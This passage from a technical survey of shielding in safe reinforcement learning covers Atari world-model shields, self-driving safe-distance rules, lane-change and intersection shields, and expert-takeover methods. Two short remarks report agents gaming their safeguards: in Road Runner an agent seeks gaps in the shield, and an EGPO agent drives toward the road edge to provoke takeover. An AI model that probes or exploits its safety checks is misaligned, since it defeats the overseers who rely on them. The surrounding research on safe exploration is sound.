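Approximate model-based shielding replaces the emulator with a world model, a neural network that learns from experience to predict what will happen next. This makes the shield fast enough for training. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, built a first version on DreamerV2, an agent that learns from play imagined in its own world model. They then built a second on its successor, DreamerV3, in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). At each step:

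1. The task policy, which aims only for a high score, proposes an action.
2. The world model imagines 512 ways the game could continue, each 15 steps long, with the task policy in control. Safety critics extend the risk estimate to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.
3. If at most five of the 512 futures contain a violation, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the action.

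The task policy learns entirely from imagined play, where nothing blocks its actions. The shield therefore affects it only by changing the real experience that the world model learns from. All the components start untrained, so the shield gives little protection early on.

The table compares DreamerV3 with and without the shield over 10 million steps of training. The violation counts cover the whole of training.

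| Game | Forbidden events | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Being hit, overheating the gun | 14,738 | 44,467 | 18,745 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | Stepping out of bounds, shooting before clearing the ball | 24 | 24 | 877,499 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | Crashing the car | 2,369 | 2,367 | 167,933 | 132,147 |
| Kung Fu Master | Losing a life or energy | 97,000 | 117,200 | 427,476 | 10,936 |
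| Seaquest | Being hit, running out of oxygen, surfacing without a diver | 4,860 | 145,550 | 73,641 | 40,147 |

With the shield, violations fell in every game, by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung Fu Master. The best score tripled in Assault and rose thirtyfold in Seaquest. It barely changed in Double Dunk and Enduro, but every agent that learned these games reached almost the same best score, so there was probably little room for improvement. In Enduro, two unshielded agents of other types had fewer violations than the shielded agent.

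These scores are weak evidence about the size of the effect, because each is the best single episode from a single training run, with the shield active. Scores can also vary widely between agents. Without a shield, DreamerV2 reached 34,753 in Assault, 20,000 points more than DreamerV3, and this difference is two-thirds as large as the gain in the table. With the shield, DreamerV2 reached 57,504 and learned considerably faster, so both versions scored higher in Assault with the shield. The thirtyfold increase in Seaquest is harder to attribute to variation between agents, since the best unshielded agent of any type reached only 34,150.

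*RECREG* is the most recent comparison, with five training runs per method in Seaquest. It also uses DreamerV3, but its shield simulates the proposed action followed by the safe policy instead of the task policy, so it assumes careful play afterwards. *RECREG* tested two separate sets of rules. One was nearly the same as the Seaquest rules in the table, and the other required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Under both, *RECREG* had a low violation rate and earned higher returns than the 2023 shield or a Lagrangian version of DreamerV3.

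### Does the score depend on the rule?

Goodall and Belardinelli think scores rose because the safety rules matched what the games reward, and they note that the two may not always match. The match is clearest in Assault and Seaquest, where the forbidden events make the player lose a life and so shorten the game.

A matching rule is not enough to raise the score, though. Goodall and Belardinelli also trained a Lagrangian agent, which was penalised under the same rules but never blocked. In Seaquest, it had 64,679 violations and a best score of 1,940, which was lower than that of the agent with no safety method. In Kung Fu Master, it had more violations than that agent and almost the same best score. The rule has to prevent failures in practice, and timing probably matters too. Goodall and Belardinelli took their safety labels from Giacobbe and colleagues, whose shield hardly raised the scores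 of agents that had finished training. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield was active during training and produced larger gains, although it also looked further ahead.

In Seaquest, the DreamerV3 agent had a looser rule than the DreamerV2 agent. The DreamerV3 agent could surface whenever it had a diver on board. The DreamerV2 agent could surface only if it had a diver and was low on oxygen, was nearly out of oxygen, or had all six divers. The stricter rule was meant to encourage good play, since a player who surfaces early with fewer than six divers loses one of them (*HackAtari*, 2024). Under this rule, the shield reduced violations from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. The stricter rule may have prevented useful trips to the surface. However, each agent was run only once and the two used different versions of Dreamer, so the rule may not be the cause.

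The human-blocking experiments tested rules that do not match the reward. In Pong, the agent earned nothing for keeping its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, but it still mastered the game. In Space Invaders, the rule forbade an effective tactic, shooting a slit through a barrier and attacking from behind it. The agent had not discovered this tactic, so the rule did not hurt its score. A conflicting rule therefore lowers the score only if the agent would otherwise have found the behavior it forbids. In Road Runner, the agent did find the forbidden behavior, and the reward for dying led it to look for gaps in the shield.

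So the match between rule and reward affects the score, but a very close match can mean that the shield intervenes less often. *RECREG* reports that DreamerV3 rarely broke the first set of Seaquest rules even without constraints, because those rules describe nearly ideal play. A shield should help most when the agent is slow to learn to survive. This may help explain why the shields of Georgescu and colleagues raised training returns in Seaquest, while the 2017 shield left the score unchanged.

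## Driving simulators

The toy car in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* only had to avoid stationary walls. On a real road, much of the danger comes from other drivers, so a shield has to make assumptions about what they might do. Those assumptions largely determine whether a shielded car can still reach its destination.

### A safe following distance

One well-known set of assumptions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed while at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Its first rule is not to hit the car in front. The car behind must stay far enough back to stop in time even if the car in front brakes hard without warning. The required distance is

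d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's reaction time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a until it reacts and then brakes at only b, while the front car brakes at B. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 6 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it reacts and another 36.75 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 36.75 − 25 = 22 metres.

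*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses this rule in a simplex shield, like those in the docking experiments. Its backup policy brakes the car until the gap is larger than the rule requires. The full rules also define a sideways distance, and a situation counts as dangerous only if both distances are too small (*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, 2026).

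### How caution rules out a merge

A car changing lanes needs a safe distance from both the car ahead and the car behind in the new lane. The table shows the total gap a 4.5-metre car needs at 72 km/h, using the reaction time and braking rates from the example, under increasingly pessimistic assumptions about the other two drivers.

| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Assumed response of the car behind | Distance ahead | Distance behind | Total gap needed |
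|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 m/s² | Reacts in 0.5 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 22 m | 22 m | 48.5 m |
| Up to 10 m/s² | Reacts in 1 s, brakes at 6 m/s² | 27 m | 36 m | 68 m |
| Up to 10 m/s² | Reacts in 1 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 27 m | 56.5 m | 88 m |
| Stops instantly | Reacts in 1 s, brakes at 4 m/s² | 47 m | 56.5 m | 108 m |

If no gap in the new lane is longer than 60 metres, the car can merge only under the first of the four sets of assumptions.

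Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise this trade-off. They write that without an upper limit on the front car's braking, a car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which prevents a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the values. Road conditions complicate this. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that using a single worst case for icy hills and dry roads would produce a car that few people want to use. In the example, a shield would require a gap of 206 metres if it assumed that its own car could brake at only 1 metre per second squared, as on ice, while the car ahead could still brake at 8.

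### Lane changes checked against every possible movement

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, built a pre-shield for highway driving. Krasowski later led the benchmark of replacement, projection and masking described earlier. The agent can change lanes to the left or right or keep going. For each option, the shield:

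1. plans a trajectory of up to 2.7 seconds and adds an emergency stop at the end;
2. computes every position that the surrounding cars could reach within their physical limits and the traffic rules;
3. allows the option only if the two never overlap and the car ends in a state from which it can stay safe.

If no option passes, a cruise control system with proven safety takes over.

The range of positions a car could occupy grows quickly. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared or brake at up to 8, it could be anywhere in a 5-metre stretch after one second, a 20-metre stretch after two and a 44-metre stretch after three. In dense traffic, these stretches leave little free road.

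The researchers used about five hours of recorded traffic from German highways. They removed one car from each recording, and the agent had to reach the place where that car had ended up, about 12 seconds later. The table combines results for two kinds of neural network, one with a memory of earlier observations.

| Training | Test | Scenarios with a collision | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | No shield | 0.8–1.3% | 95–97% |
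| Shield | Shield | 0% | 75–88% |
| No shield | Shield | 0% | 87% |
| Shield | No shield | 23–27% | 25–62% lower than without a shield in training |

The shielded agents needed one million training steps, compared with three million for the unshielded ones, and caused no collisions during training. At first they changed lanes about once per scenario, while the unshielded agents did so about five times. Both groups ended at about 0.2 lane changes per scenario, but the shielded agents reached that level in far fewer steps. Blocking actions therefore prevented a lot of useless exploration. Training with the shield still took 16 times as long, because each step took almost 50 times as much computation.

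In the third row, an agent trained without the shield reached the goal less often as soon as the researchers switched the shield on, but it still did as well as or better than the agents trained with it. The shield's restrictions during the test therefore account for most of the drop in goals reached, and shielded training did not reduce that drop. The last row shows another case of agents depending on their shield.

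### City intersections

Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extended the method to city traffic in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*. They used recordings from three intersections in Aachen, Germany, and trained each agent for 500,000 steps. One part of the shield checks distances within lanes and during lane changes. The other keeps the car out of an intersection whenever another vehicle could get there at the same time. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the agent reached its goal, with collisions in brackets.

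| Shield | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% (4.1%) | 44.4% (7.2%) | 75.0% (1.4%) |
| Lane checks only | 75.8% (1.9%) | 54.6% (4.6%) | 71.2% (2.4%) |
| Intersection checks only | 43.3% (4.5%) | 30.4% (4.9%) | 51.7% (2.4%) |
| Both | 29.9% (0%) | 25.3% (0%) | 28.8% (0%) |

The lane checks raised the success rate by about 10 percentage points at two of the three sites. The researchers attribute this to the agent having fewer and safer actions to learn from, but with one agent per site and condition, part of the difference could be due to chance. The intersection checks reduced success at every site. Only the full shield prevented all collisions.

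The full shield reduced performance by 19 to 46 percentage points. The gap stayed roughly constant throughout training, so more training would probably not have closed it. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the gap to cautious settings and suggest adding traffic rules to the predictions. A shield that takes right of way into account can rule out many of the movements by other vehicles that it now has to allow for.

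### Continuous steering and a simple CARLA test

Later highway shields correct steering and acceleration directly. Wang (2022) used a barrier-based shield of this kind in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*. The shielded agent caused no accidents while learning and reached its goal as often as an unshielded one.

Lenient assumptions about safe following distance probably helped. Wang's safe distance assumes that drivers react instantly and that all cars can brake equally hard, so it is zero for two cars at the same speed. The barrier condition adds a margin, but with the default setting a car may still follow about 7 metres behind another at a steady 72 km/h. The 2020 highway study used a similar distance in its reward. At that speed, its assumptions of a 0.32-second reaction time and equal braking give 6.4 metres, less than a third of the 22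 metres in the worked example.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff return to predicting all lawful movements, this time with continuous actions. They also report safety guarantees without a loss of performance. In their view, simple worst-case assumptions are suitable for short planning horizons but impractical for long ones.

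Zoon's (2021) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two shields in the CARLA driving simulator. One predicts the next state, and the other keeps the agent's action close to that of a safe policy. With either shield, the agents had no collisions in training or testing, and they were about as efficient as the unshielded baseline or more so. However, the tasks were easy. The agents drove along a straight lane, first alone and then with other vehicles, so the shields had little useful behavior to block.

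### An expert that takes over

*Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) replaces the safety calculation with an expert, which is an already trained driving policy. In this method, called EGPO, the expert takes over when the agent proposes an action that the expert would be very unlikely to choose, and the agent learns from the expert's actions. A penalty that adjusts during training discourages the agent from relying on takeovers.

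The agents trained in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates new roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. Each method had five runs of about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, on 100 scenes. The collision cost stayed close to zero during training. For testing, the agents drove through 50 new scenes without the expert.

| Method | Routes completed | Collision cost per test episode |
|---|---|---|
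| The expert itself | 86% | 1.26 |
| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| EGPO, no reward for driving | 79% | 0.43 |
| Offline learning from 250,000 expert steps | 72% | 0.24 |
| SAC with a Lagrangian penalty, no expert | 65% | 2.21 |
| EGPO, takeover based on distance | 57% | 0.91 |
| Imitation of 250,000 expert steps | 57% | 0.13 |
| EGPO, no penalty for takeovers | 0% | 1.00 |

Much of EGPO's gain seems to come from the expert's knowledge. EGPO's route completion rate was 20 percentage points higher than the Lagrangian agent's, and the version with no driving reward was still 14 points higher. That version could learn only from the expert's demonstrations and from when the expert took over. Offline learning from recorded expert driving also beat the Lagrangian agent.

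The distance-based version is closest to an ordinary shield, since the expert took over only when the car got too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. It completed no more routes than the Lagrangian agent, despite having the same expert. Peng and colleagues explain that simple rules miss many dangerous situations. When the expert takes over based on its own judgement, the agent also gets feedback on poor driving that is not yet dangerous. To separate the effects of protection and teaching, they would have needed a version in which the expert prevents accidents but the agent learns nothing from the expert's actions.

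The 200,000 steps also don't include the expert's own training, which used very large batches, took a long time and relied on extra penalties for dangerous driving. With experts that completed only 60% or 30% of routes, collisions during training rose and the agent's return fell. Without a penalty for takeovers, the agent learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road so that the expert would take over.

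In a small trial on a single map, a person served as the expert. After 15,000 steps, the agent completed 90% of its test drives, with a total collision cost of about 6 during training. The Lagrangian version of SAC needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%, with a collision cost of 452. An agent trained only to imitate 15,000 steps of human driving completed none of its test drives.

An agent can also learn to drive a MetaDrive road without a guardian. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which learns a world model, completed all 10 of its test drives after 4 million steps, 20 times as much experience as EGPO used. SafeDreamer trained and tested on the same road, so its results may not carry over to other roads.

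### Shields for uncertain perception

A car's sensors may report an 80% chance of an obstacle, but most shields need a yes or no. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, a different group from the one behind *CBF-RL*, adjust the agent's preferences instead of blocking actions outright. The new probability of an action is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

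where π(a | s) is the agent's original probability of taking it, and P(safe | s) is the average safety of its choices. In their example, the agent accelerates with probability 0.5, there is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If every other action were perfectly safe, the shield would reduce the probability of accelerating from 50% to about 22%. A second part of the method, the safety loss, trains the agent to prefer safe actions, including ones it has not tried.

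The driving task was a simplified version of Car Racing, in which a car must complete a lap without driving on the grass. The agents trained with PPO for 600,000 steps, with five runs per method. The comparison included a hard shield, which rejects unsafe actions until the agent picks an allowed one. Returns and violations are on separate scales from 0 to 1.

| Method | Return, smooth track | Violations, smooth track | Return, winding track | Violations, winding track |
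|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Hard shield, perfect sensors | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Hard shield, noisy sensors | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Probabilistic shield and safety loss, perfect sensors | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Probabilistic shield and safety loss, noisy sensors | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Safety loss only, perfect sensors | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.20 |

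With perfect sensors, the hard shield led to more violations than using no shield. Yang and colleagues explain that the sensors detect nearby grass but not the car's speed or momentum, so an action that looks safe can still send the car sliding off the track. As published, the rule also does not use the sensor in front of the car. An agent that depends on such a shield has little chance to learn what the shield misses.

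Surprisingly, violations did not rise with noisy sensors under either shield, and returns were higher. But the sensors were still more than 99% accurate, so the results may not hold in fog or with a dirty camera. The last row suggests that the safety loss, rather than the shield, produced most of the improvement in driving.

Looking further ahead might help a shield account for momentum. In a PAC-MAN-like game, extending the probabilistic shield's lookahead from one step to three reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57 and slightly raised the return. But the time per evaluation rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds, and looking four steps ahead took 27 seconds, which is far too slow for a moving car.

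### Cautious driving and unfinished routes

A shielded car may get a lower return because it arrives late or because it never arrives, and it is often impossible to tell which from the return alone. MetaDrive rewards progress along the route and adds a bonus of 20 at the end, but it does not reward speed, so a slow car that arrives loses no reward. The imitation agent's return was only 8% below the expert's (362 against 392), yet it completed 57% of routes, while the expert completed 86%.

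That agent was also slow, averaging 15 km/h compared with EGPO's 28 km/h, but slowness alone probably does not explain its failures. An episode could last about five minutes, long enough to drive 1.25 kilometres at 15 km/h, and the returns suggest that the routes were shorter than 400 metres if the reward counts metres. Many of its failed drives must have ended with the car stuck or off the road.

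In Car Racing, the agent loses 0.1 points per frame and an episode lasts at most 1,000 frames, so driving slowly can lower the score by at most 100 points. On the smooth track with perfect sensors, the agent with the probabilistic shield scored about 135 points less than the unshielded one. Slow driving cannot explain the whole gap, so the shielded agent must also have covered less of the track or sometimes driven off the map.

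The highway results look more like the effect of caution. The shielded and unshielded agents drove at almost the same average speed as the original human drivers, but the shielded agents missed more goals. Each scenario lasts only about 12 seconds, so a car that waits for a larger gap can run out of time. On a real highway, it could change lanes a little later, though the delay would still be a failure if its exit were close.

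Driving studies can also measure how much an agent's caution disrupts other traffic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) trained an agent to cross intersections while making other cars brake as little as possible, and used predictions of those cars' movements to limit the actions the agent could try.

Krasowski and colleagues left a fourth intersection in Aachen out of their experiments because the shielded car mostly stopped there and could not reach its goal. Extra time would probably not have helped. The shield took no account of traffic lights or signs, so it could not use a green light to determine that the way was clear.
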